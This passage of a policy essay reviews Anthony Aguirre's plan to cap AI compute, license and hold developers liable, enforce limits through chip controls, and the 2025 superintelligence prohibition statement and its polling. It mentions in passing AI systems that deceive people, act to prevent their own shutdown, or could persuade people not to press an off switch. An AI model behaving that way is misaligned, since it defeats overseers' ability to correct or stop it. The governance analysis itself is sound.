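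The rule in Appendix A is to count every computation that could have changed the output, including training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If another AI system produced some of the data, its compute counts too, and the count continues back to the point where a person significantly changed the input.

The rule matters most for distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That is half the reporting threshold. Suppose a company trains a model of this size on text from a larger one, which took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train and another 10^25 to write the text. The small model's total is then

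4 × 10^26 + 10^25 + 5 × 10^24 = 4.15 × 10^26 FLOP

The small model's own training makes up only about 1% of this total. Without the rule, the company could keep the large model private and sell the small one without reporting it.

The rule would be hard to apply to text from the web, because chatbots have written some of it and a developer can't trace which ones or how much compute they used. A workable standard would need a shortcut, such as exempting text from before chatbots became common. The rule also has a loophole. It doesn't count models that a person tries out and discards, so a company that trained twenty models and kept the best would report only one.

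### The caps

The second measure would limit the total compute used to produce any AI output to 10^27 FLOP and the rate of operation to 10^20 FLOP/s. The limits would apply to companies that create or host models, but not to their users.

A system running at the maximum rate would use up the maximum total in

10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days. Earlier outputs count towards later ones, so the caps also limit how long a system could work without people. If training took half the total, the system could run at full speed for 58 days before it needed significant human input. At a hundredth of that speed it could run for almost 16 years, so this is a real constraint only on very fast systems.

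The speed that 10^20 FLOP/s allows depends on the task. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed 560 trillion operations for each token, a word or piece of a word, and that about seven tokens a second matches the speed of human thought. Multiplying the two gives about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and his range for producing text at human speed is 10^15 to 10^16. The cap would therefore allow an AI to produce text at 10,000 to 100,000 times human speed.

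Reasoning models use far more compute because they work through many steps before they answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question in ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. Dividing the compute by the human solving time gives 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and he uses the middle value, 10^20. At that value, the cap would limit o3-style reasoning to roughly human speed. But by his figures, newer hardware and software had already cut the compute needed for GPT-4-level text about tenfold, and a similar saving for reasoning would allow ten times human speed under the same cap.

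It is also unclear what counts as one system. Under the definition in Appendix A, the compute used for two customers' separate chatbot conversations shouldn't be added together, because neither conversation affects the other. But the appendix also suggests approximating a system's speed by the speed of the whole computing cluster. A cluster of about 100,000 H100s would then reach the cap even if it was only answering millions of unrelated questions. The definition better fits what Aguirre wants to prevent, because it would add up the compute of thousands of agents working together on one project, which is one of the routes to superintelligence he describes.

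Aguirre's proposed cap on total compute is 10^27 FLOP, which no system trained by March 2025 had reached. That is 50 times his estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and he says estimates for other models of mid-2024 are within a factor of a few of GPT-4's. The 2023 pause letter had asked companies to stop at GPT-4's level. Aguirre's cap has a narrower purpose, to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he admits that a compute limit is unlikely to stop dangerous AGI unless it is "quite low".

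Outsiders cannot easily tell how close later models have come to the cap, because companies often keep their training compute secret. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some of the notable models they compared. This secrecy is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, even for people who reject the cap.

### Liability and licences

The third measure could take effect sooner, because courts already award damages for harm. Aguirre wants the law to treat building and running a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like handling explosives. Liability would be strict, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full damages from any company responsible, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves.

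Suppose a hospital loses its patient records because an autonomous agent makes a mistake. One company trained the model, a second turned it into an agent and a third hosted it. Under ordinary rules, the hospital would have to work out which company was at fault, perhaps by examining a model whose inner workings nobody understands. Under Aguirre's rules, it could sue whichever had the most money. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a dangerous project to stop before it caused harm.

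Safe harbours would return a developer to ordinary liability. A system could qualify by being weak, narrow or passive, by being provably controllable, or by using no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow. For most of these criteria, the developer would submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. For the compute criterion, credible estimates of the compute used would be enough.

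This compute exemption is the weakest part of the proposal. It would cover models trained with up to 10^26 FLOP and run at up to 10^19 FLOP/s. GPT-4 was trained with a fifth of that FLOP limit. If better algorithms made it possible to build AGI with 10^26 FLOP, its makers could escape strict liability no matter how dangerous it was. It would make more sense to exempt only systems that also lack at least one of the three properties.

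Liability also cannot deter a disaster that leaves no one to sue, or damage far larger than a company's assets. Aguirre accepts that lawsuits are the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm, and his fourth measure is a licensing system with five tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
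| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

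GPT-4 belongs in RT-1 by the examples in Appendix D, because it is general but neither autonomous nor expert. The appendix lists o3 as strong in intelligence, and o3 is also general, so it would probably be in RT-2. It might move to RT-3 if a developer gave it software for acting alone. Aguirre would put some narrow systems, such as one with expertise in virology, in a higher tier than the table suggests. Models that anyone can download would get no exemption, because users can remove the safeguards.

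AGI would therefore be legal in principle under the plan, but only after its makers had met a standard that nobody can meet today.

Licensing may also strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to an earlier licensing proposal, objects that established companies would have the full models while everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them, would get only restricted access. Aguirre shares the worry about concentrated power but doubts that open models are the answer, since open operating systems haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. He suggests publicly owned and non-profit AI, payments to people whose data trains the models, and a public fund that holds shares in AI companies. The caps would also help by limiting how powerful a company's private model can be. But none of these measures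 makes audits more affordable for small companies.

### Enforcement through chips

Software is easy to copy and hide, while the most advanced chips are expensive and come from very few companies. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that etch them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the vast majority. Aguirre thinks governments could therefore verify the caps if a handful of companies cooperated.

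The chips themselves would help enforce the limits. Each would contain a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, and a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could grant or refuse permission to use the chip. Aguirre describes several possible controls.

The governor checks the chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. Slow networks can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Timing replies to several stations narrows the area.

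Each chip connects only to chips on an approved list. Training a large model currently requires very fast links among thousands of chips, so the list limits the size of the cluster.

Under a **metered licence**, the governor permits a fixed amount of compute, after which the chips stop until it grants more. A cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would use up a licence for 10^23 FLOP in about 28 hours. Several governors could share control, for example by requiring any two of three to approve each renewal.

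With **attested training**, the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model. A regulator could use this proof to check a developer's report independently.

The controls could also include a speed limit on running models, which would enforce the second cap directly.

It is less clear how soon any of this would work. The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, describes all four measures as possible with today's technology, and Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) were more pessimistic when they assessed his plan alongside others in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They gave their lowest readiness rating to both chip location tracking and hardware controls on chip use, meaning that neither has even a working prototype.

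The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Aguirre concedes that a robust system would need changes to later generations of chips. But his comparison with phones is too optimistic. A phone's security protects its owner from a thief, whereas these controls would have to restrain the chip's owner, which might be a government with a laboratory and the time to take the chip apart.

Barnett and colleagues give their highest rating to simpler methods that are ready now, namely tracking shipments, inspecting data centres and monitoring them continuously. A government could therefore start enforcing the caps without new chips, but inspectors in data centres are more intrusive than the automatic reports Aguirre has in mind. A minimally invasive version of his plan is probably several years away.

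### From an American pause to an international agency

Appendix B gives an example of how the caps could spread from one country to the rest of the world. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. The government would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. This first step would have caused little disruption in March 2025, since no existing system had reached the limit.

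Within about a year, American companies would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, had set a similar requirement for runs above 10^26 FLOP. Chipmakers would add the necessary controls, and clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote governor.

The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would next negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict exports of high-end chips to non-members and help countries that joined to manage their AI systems. In the last stage, chips would report their compute use directly to the agency as well as to the organisation already monitoring them. The agency could lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could prove that larger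 systems were safe.

The threat to lift the pause gives other countries a reason to cooperate, but it also makes the first stage fragile. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Treaties usually take much longer. A cap well above current systems reduces the danger, because American companies could keep advancing until they reached it.

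### How long the caps would last

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed cap gradually allows more capable systems. Aguirre acknowledges this in his notes, citing a study in which the compute that image-recognition systems needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI improved as quickly, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

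In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith cites a broader 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which puts the halving time at about eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was giving his own views. The last column of the table below shows how low the cap would have to be in March 2030 to have the same effect as 10^27 FLOP had in March 2025.

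| Rate of progress | Compute needed after one year | Time until a tenth is enough | Equivalent cap in March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's figure for image recognition | 40% | 2.5 years | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Halving every 8 months | 35% | 2.2 years | 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Halving every 5 months | 19% | 1.4 years | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Halving every 14 months | 55% | 3.9 years | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

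At the middle rate, a developer in October 2026 could achieve with about 2 × 10^26 FLOP what took 10^27 when the essay appeared. By 2030, the equivalent cap would be below GPT-4's training compute at three of the four rates. An agency that kept to the plan would therefore have to lower the limit repeatedly, and training runs of a size that was once legal would become illegal.

Small clusters would become a problem too. A cluster just below 10^18 FLOP/s needs no governor and would take about 32 years to perform 10^27 FLOP. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, which takes less than seven years at the middle rate, it could match a training run of that size in under two weeks. Aguirre adds that the price of a given amount of computing power has fallen by about 30% a year, so more people could afford such a cluster.

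These are extrapolations, and the rate could rise or fall. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but thinks AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. He concludes that a large coalition could rely on compute controls for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer, but that algorithmic progress may rule out pauses lasting decades. That seems about right, and it fits Aguirre's more modest claim that the caps would gain "valuable time".

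Regulators could also judge a model by what it can do. The campaign group ControlAI proposes licensing developers whose models exceed compute thresholds, tests of general intelligence, or perhaps both. Tests would help regulators catch small, efficient models, but a developer can run them only after at least some training, when the dangerous system may already exist. Compute is a cruder measure, but an inspector can check it before training starts.

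### Surveillance, cheating and rivals

Aguirre expects complaints about privacy and admits that government control of compute would look a lot like nationalising it. He replies that the rules would cover only large clusters, that the chips could report how much they compute without revealing data or models, and that the monitoring software could be open to inspection. He also thinks it would be safer for governments to control compute than to merge with the companies that own the most powerful AI.

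This is a good answer for a system that only counts compute. It doesn't help with algorithms, since people can develop those with far less equipment. Carlsmith argues that ruling out secret AI projects everywhere with high confidence would require surveillance much scarier than compute monitoring. Barnett and colleagues list possible measures, including tracking the location of important researchers and watching their computers. Aguirre's plan avoids most of this by leaving ordinary algorithm research alone, but that is also why his caps would become less effective over time. He doesn't say how he would choose between protecting privacy and prolonging the pause once the caps began to fail.

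Countries might also cheat. The United States could probably detect a large new data centre in China, but not a team of mathematicians. A government could also expel the inspectors and resume training openly. Carlsmith suggests that countries might deliberately build approved data centres where others could attack them if an agreement collapsed. This might deter cheating, but it would make a mistaken accusation very dangerous.

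Secrecy is a further obstacle to letting development resume. A national regulator can read a company's secrets to judge whether its system is safe, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. An international agency would need staff from rival countries, and the United States would worry that its algorithms would reach China. The agency could still enforce a cap on compute, because counting compute reveals little about the algorithms, but it couldn't easily review the safety cases that would justify lifting the cap.

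Critics of any limit also argue that a rival will race regardless. Carlsmith shows with a simple example why this needn't be true. A government thinks that building superintelligence first carries a 50% risk of extinction, that the risk is 60% if its rival builds it first, and that it falls to 10% if both hold back. Suppose it values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a world that neither dominates at 70, and extinction at 0. (These four values are invented.) If both race, suppose that each has an even chance of winning. The government's expected results are then:

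| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Government races | 50 | 33 |

The government does best to race if its rival races and stop if its rival stops, so a trustworthy agreement could last without much force. But this depends on how dangerous the government thinks superintelligence is. If it put the risk of building superintelligence alone below 37%, it would race even against a rival that had stopped.

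*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no country that understood the threat would want to rush ahead. It points out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons on its enemies. The example shows governments avoiding suicide, but it is weaker evidence that they would obey a ban, because North Korea built its weapons against international law, and with superintelligence, building it is the dangerous part.

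### Stricter plans

*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in 2024, goes further than Aguirre and aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the first of its three phases, countries pass laws that stop anyone from developing AI beyond human control. In the second, international institutions keep rivalry from undermining those laws. In the third, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. The plan includes licences based on compute and bans on dangerous abilities, such as self-improvement.

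In the institute's podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti argued that people need a way to measure intelligence to predict what a system will be able to do before building it. Such a measure could eventually replace compute as the basis for limits, but it doesn't exist yet.

Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own because all frontier development would go through a single international body. He would support it too, but thinks it would take even more political will. A single body would avoid competition between national projects but concentrate a great deal of power.

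Other campaigners want much lower caps. *Taking control* (2023) recommends 10^24 FLOP, and so do Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They reason that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the limit should leave a wide margin.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight of training | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP |
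| Chips that bring monitoring | A cluster of about 1,000 H100s | More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent |
| Research on algorithms | No general limit | Restricted if it leads towards superintelligence or endangers verification |

The lower limit would have ruled out GPT-4. It also fits the smaller number of chips, because 16 H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Someone with a few unregistered chips therefore couldn't break the main limit quickly, though they could pass the monitoring threshold in a week.

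Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to mean giving up useful AI, cost industry money, end the American lead and create some new openings for authoritarian rule. Inspections might also expose sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

Their plan would last longer than Aguirre's, since it leaves more room for algorithms to improve and tries to slow that improvement. It is also harder to adopt, because it would forbid a kind of training that many companies already do. Aguirre's higher cap is the more realistic first step for governments that are undecided about the danger, though governments convinced that superintelligence is close would have reason to prefer the lower cap.

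### Tool AI

Aguirre would still allow powerful "Tool AI", his name for systems that stay under human control because they lack high autonomy, generality or intelligence, or because their makers can guarantee control. He restated the idea in *A Better Path for AI* in 2026. Tools can still be dangerous, but he compares the difference between Tool AI and AGI to the difference between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

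Tool AI could include a medical system that answers questions but takes no action, or a very capable program that only designs proteins. Several limited systems could also work together. One might propose an experiment, another check it for danger and a third write the instructions, while a scientist approved each step. The combination would be general and capable, although none of its parts would be close to AGI. Aguirre accepts that this could take more engineering than a single giant model, and he hopes compute caps would make the effort worthwhile.

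Aguirre demands guaranteed control for more autonomous tools. A guarantee must include a number, such as the probability of a certain failure, and a reason to believe it. Engineers already provide such figures in other safety-critical fields. He hopes they will also be able to prove mathematically that an AI system has certain properties, for example that a person can always shut it down. They can do this now for short programs and simple properties, and AI may help them do it for larger programs.

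The 2015 research-priorities document explained why no proof can show that a system is "beneficial". Aguirre's target, a working off switch, is easier because engineers can define it much more precisely than a good outcome. The proof would still depend on its assumptions. It might show that the machine stops when somebody presses the switch, without ruling out that a clever system could persuade people not to press it.

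### How much Tool AI could provide

Aguirre claims that Tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". His best example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which shows that some extremely valuable AI needs far less compute than the caps allow. Training it took roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about a 100,000th of GPT-4's training compute. A system running at his speed limit would perform that many operations in two seconds.

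He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought the language models of GPT-4's generation were enough for 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. Aguirre expects companies to shift from building bigger models to making smaller ones better and more specialised. For scientific research, he would give existing biologists and physicists better tools instead of building artificial ones.

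AlphaFold shows that narrow AI can solve some important problems, but not how many. But Aguirre mentions that driving, which looks like a narrow task, requires broad knowledge of the world to handle rare situations reliably. Medicine and scientific research may be more like driving than like predicting protein shapes. Carlsmith guesses that limits will require greater sacrifices than Aguirre hopes, and warns supporters of limits not to play them down. The claim that Tool AI could provide "almost everything" is therefore best read as a hope, though there is much better support for the claim that it could provide a great deal.

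Tool AI would bring problems of its own. Aguirre discusses four:

- Criminals could get expert help with weapons, so he wants strict limits on which powerful models companies release to the public.
- Machines could impersonate people, which he would address with laws, watermarks and better ways to trace information to its source.
- Large numbers of people could still lose their jobs over a period of years, even without AGI. He thinks that some form of basic income or assets will probably be necessary.
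- Companies could use AI to manipulate their customers. He would require AI assistants to put their users' interests first, as a lawyer must do for a client.

His answer to whether people can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe". He thinks decent institutions could do it if the tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, and he can't see how more powerful ones would make the job easier. The safe alternative therefore depends on governments solving several problems they have so far handled badly. He gives social media as an example of such a failure.

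He would also like AI to improve government. AI could help hostile groups understand each other's real concerns, or let an official "talk to a city" by summarising what millions of residents want. For national security, he proposes an Apollo programme for secure and trustworthy AI instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The programme would fund chip controls, provably secure software and scientific research with AI. This gives governments something to compete over besides AGI, but it may not be enough for a government that expects AGI to decide the next war.

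### Waiting or rushing

Aguirre concedes that waiting would delay cures and that people might miss some benefits of AGI that tools can never provide. He still favours waiting, because people could build AGI later but couldn't try again if they rushed and got it wrong.

The argument is strong but incomplete, because waiting has risks too. Carlsmith cites a 2026 analysis in which Nick Bostrom considers only people alive now, some of whom would die during any delay. The decision therefore depends mostly on how fast the danger falls during the delay, even if it is very high at the start. Bostrom usually finds that a delay of a few years at most is best.

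A short calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence built now would cause a catastrophe, *d* the yearly risk of dying from something else, and *x* the amount by which another year of safety research would reduce *p*. Assume that safe superintelligence would remove the other risk completely. Another year's wait improves the chance of survival if

(1 − *d*) × (1 − *p* + *x*) > 1 − *p*

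When *d* is small, this means that *x* must be larger than about *d* × (1 − *p*).

Carlsmith puts the average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%. If *p* is 10%, another year of delay is worthwhile when research reduces the danger by about 0.7 percentage points. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, so a reduction of about 0.09 points is enough. He thinks research could easily achieve this for at least a few years, and he gives great weight to future generations. He supports a delay of several years, possibly quite a bit longer.

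The answer is less clear for a long wait. Over ten years, about 7% of people would die at that yearly rate. The wait would benefit an average person alive today only if it cut the danger from 10% to below 3%, whereas a cut to just over 9% would be enough for civilisation. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of humanity can therefore support a much longer delay than someone who is seventy and ill.

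Aguirre would wait until AGI is "guaranteed safe", which may be too strict a standard. The first years of research might remove most of the danger and the next ten years very little. After those first years, waiting longer could do more harm than good, even if AGI were still not guaranteed safe. Carlsmith makes the same criticism of people who demand formal proof or near-total scientific agreement before development resumes.

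## The superintelligence statement and the essays of 2026

On 22 October 2025, seven months after *Keep the Future Human* appeared, the Future of Life Institute put its main demand into one sentence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

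In a short preamble, the institute accepts that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity. It notes that many leading companies want to build superintelligence within a decade, and mentions fears that range from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction. It doesn't argue for any of these fears. It says the purpose is to create "common knowledge" that more and more experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. A senator with private doubts about superintelligence may keep quiet until it is obvious that other senators have seen the same list of signatories.

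The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses a weaker definition, "most cognitive tasks". (The institute's website dates the release to 27 March 2026, five months after the launch.) A system that beat everyone at two thirds of all tasks would be superintelligent only under the release's definition. The preamble is the better guide because it is part of what people signed.

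### The two conditions

In its 2024 position page, the institute had demanded a moratorium of at least 15 years. The statement has no minimum period, so the prohibition could end in three years or never. It also requires scientific consensus instead of provable guarantees, a more realistic standard. Engineers, for example, agree that airliners are safe enough to fly even though nobody has proved mathematically that none will crash.

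Nobody has the job of deciding when either condition is met. If 80% of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did not, people could argue for years about whether that was a broad consensus. It is just as unclear whether Americans could give the public's consent on behalf of everyone else. The prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions are met, but a government could still keep it after that.

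*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the change from the 2023 letter to the superintelligence statement as a shift in tone from "pause" to "prohibition". Stuart Russell, who signed both the letter and the statement, said in the press release that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Tegmark said in the same release that experts "want to ban it". Tegmark's description is closer to the text, because a prohibition that can later be lifted is still a prohibition. An unapproved drug, for example, is illegal to sell even though the company can return to regulators with better evidence.

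### Who signed

The signatories come from a much wider range of public life than those of the earlier letters. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Prince Harry, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two evangelical leaders also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Center organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, so it is an ally of the institute, but the list of signatories supports its claim.

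The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported over 800 signatories at the launch. By that evening the Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000. The total reached 71,390 by 26 July 2026, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than twice the pause letter's 31,810. Anyone can sign online, so the total mostly measures how widely the statement spread. The range of prominent signatories is better evidence of a change in opinion.

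The statement's signatories don't all want the same thing. Bengio spoke of finding out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies he would build it under the right conditions. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". The actor Stephen Fry saw "simply no need" for it. They can all support a prohibition today, but the coalition would probably split if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

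### What one sentence can tell the public

*Keep the Future Human* gives its reasons over 62 pages, and readers can accept or reject each one separately. A reader unconvinced by the analogy of a fern in charge of General Motors may still worry about governments fighting over AGI. The statement gives almost no reasons. It shows the public who agrees with it, and a reader who knows nothing about AI can reasonably take notice that Bannon and Rice both signed.

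A more detailed statement would have attracted fewer signatories. Aguirre could propose a cap of 10^27 FLOP because he didn't need anyone else's agreement, but a retired admiral and a duke would have had little basis for endorsing that number. The drawback of omitting such detail is that readers learn nothing about how a prohibition would work, and each can imagine the version they like best.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and signed the statement, thinks the specific demand in the 2023 pause letter did harm. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he recalls that he refused to sign the letter but was glad it existed. He now considers that a mistake, because critics have used the letter for years to mock everyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause at GPT-4. He places the new statement between that letter and the 2023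 sentence on extinction, which asked for no particular policy.

His complaint also explains an advantage of the new wording. The pause letter had a deadline, and everyone could see that the companies ignored it. A prohibition with no date cannot fail as publicly, but the public will also find it harder to tell whether the campaign is making progress.

### The poll

Three days before the launch, the institute published a survey of American opinion, summarised in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The firm Bryson Gillette had questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel. It weighted the answers to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

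The institute's three headline figures were that 5% supported fast, unregulated development, 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, and 73% wanted robust regulation. The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* make it possible to break down the answers on superhuman AI. (Transformer discloses that the institute gives money to its publisher.)

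| What should happen with superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Answers that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder, probably "not sure" | About 4% |

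The 11% and 4% come from subtracting rounded figures, so each could be off by a point or so.

The 64% therefore combines two opinions. Only the 34% clearly agree with the statement, which would allow superintelligence under certain conditions. The 30% want a stricter rule, though they would presumably prefer the statement's prohibition to none.

The 5% figure is more misleading. The institute calls it support for the status quo, but companies now develop AI through normal business processes, and including the people who chose that option raises the share to 16%. Tegmark went further in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone outside the 5%, including people who were unsure and people content to leave the matter to business. At a meeting the institute held in New Orleans in January 2026, Aguirre reportedly said that 95%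 of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated. He may have had another survey in mind, because in this one 73% supported heavy regulation and 12% opposed strong regulation.

Wording probably affected the answers too. Most respondents had never had to consider superhuman AI, so Bryson Gillette described it to them first. The description was fair to both sides in saying that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. But it also said that many researchers thought the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks, which is alarming to read just before giving an opinion, although few respondents seem to have believed it. The word "safe" in one of the answers was a bigger problem, because few people will say they want a dangerous technology before anyone has checked it.

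The answers on regulation show how easily people agree with such proposals. "Slow, heavily regulated" development was the most popular approach overall, followed by regulation like that for pharmaceuticals and then regulation like that for software. Governments regulate software far more lightly than drugs, so many people must have agreed with conflicting approaches. Among respondents who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular option, but 52% supported unrestricted development. More than half supported each, so some must have supported both.

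The institute also emphasises that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette measured knowledge with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. However, respondents gained points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, which favoured anyone who already thought AI was dangerous. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to letting technology companies decide.

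Independent polls broadly agree with the institute's. The institute cites Quinnipiac University, which found in April 2025 that 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and the Pew Research Center, which found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to use it responsibly. The best comparison on a pause is from 2023, when the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose one. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support with other wordings, and Rethink Priorities thought its own more neutral question might explain the gap. The institute's poll, whose question added "until safety is proven", found 64% support for an immediate pause.

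Americans clearly worry about AI and want more regulation. Their support for a prohibition on superintelligence is less certain, because none of these independent polls included a question about one. The institute describes its survey as the first large public survey specifically about such systems.

### The fear of a global authority

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz set out their objections in his post, along with several replies.

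Ball thought the sentence was pleasant to sign only because it didn't say how to achieve its aim. In his view, if countries didn't coordinate, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. If they did, they would need an organisation that could stop any laboratory anywhere, and he thought a global body with essentially unchecked power would be worse.

Mowshowitz replied that these were not the only two choices, and that people could publicly oppose superintelligence without endorsing a world authority. If they were the only choices, he added, Ball and Krishnan were recommending that someone build superintelligence as soon as possible, which people would not like to sign either. He also found Krishnan inconsistent, because Krishnan did not expect even AGI any time soon, and a ban on something far beyond AGI would then hardly affect AI companies for years.

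Ball is right that a prohibition must reach every country able to build superintelligence. A country that bans an unsafe drug protects its own people even if its neighbours sell it, but a superintelligence built in one country would put people everywhere at risk. The enforcer's power need not be unchecked, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world, but it has no army and depends on its member states to act on what it finds. Aguirre proposed an AI agency on that model. Ball's worry becomes more serious as algorithms improve, because inspectors would have to watch more groups, including smaller ones.

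The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out a plan. Ball replied that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to waiting until it was proven safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, guessed that the institute had included that condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

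Ball's best point is that scientists can't reach a consensus on the safety of systems they aren't allowed to build or test. They could learn a lot from weaker systems, which would stay legal, but somebody would eventually have to decide whether those results applied to a much more capable one. The statement makes that decision depend on a consensus that might never form.

Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. The comparison shows that a moral demand can come before a legal definition. But child labour laws did a great deal of good even while many employers broke them, whereas a single violation of a ban on superintelligence might cause the disaster the ban was meant to prevent.

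One of Mowshowitz's readers objected to the second condition, asking whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to mobile phones, had ever won public approval in advance. Hardly any did, because the public was rarely asked. For most inventions this did little lasting damage, since people could regulate or abandon them later. The signatories fear that people would not get a second chance with superintelligence, and if they are right, earlier technologies are a poor precedent for it.

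### From the declaration to A Better Path

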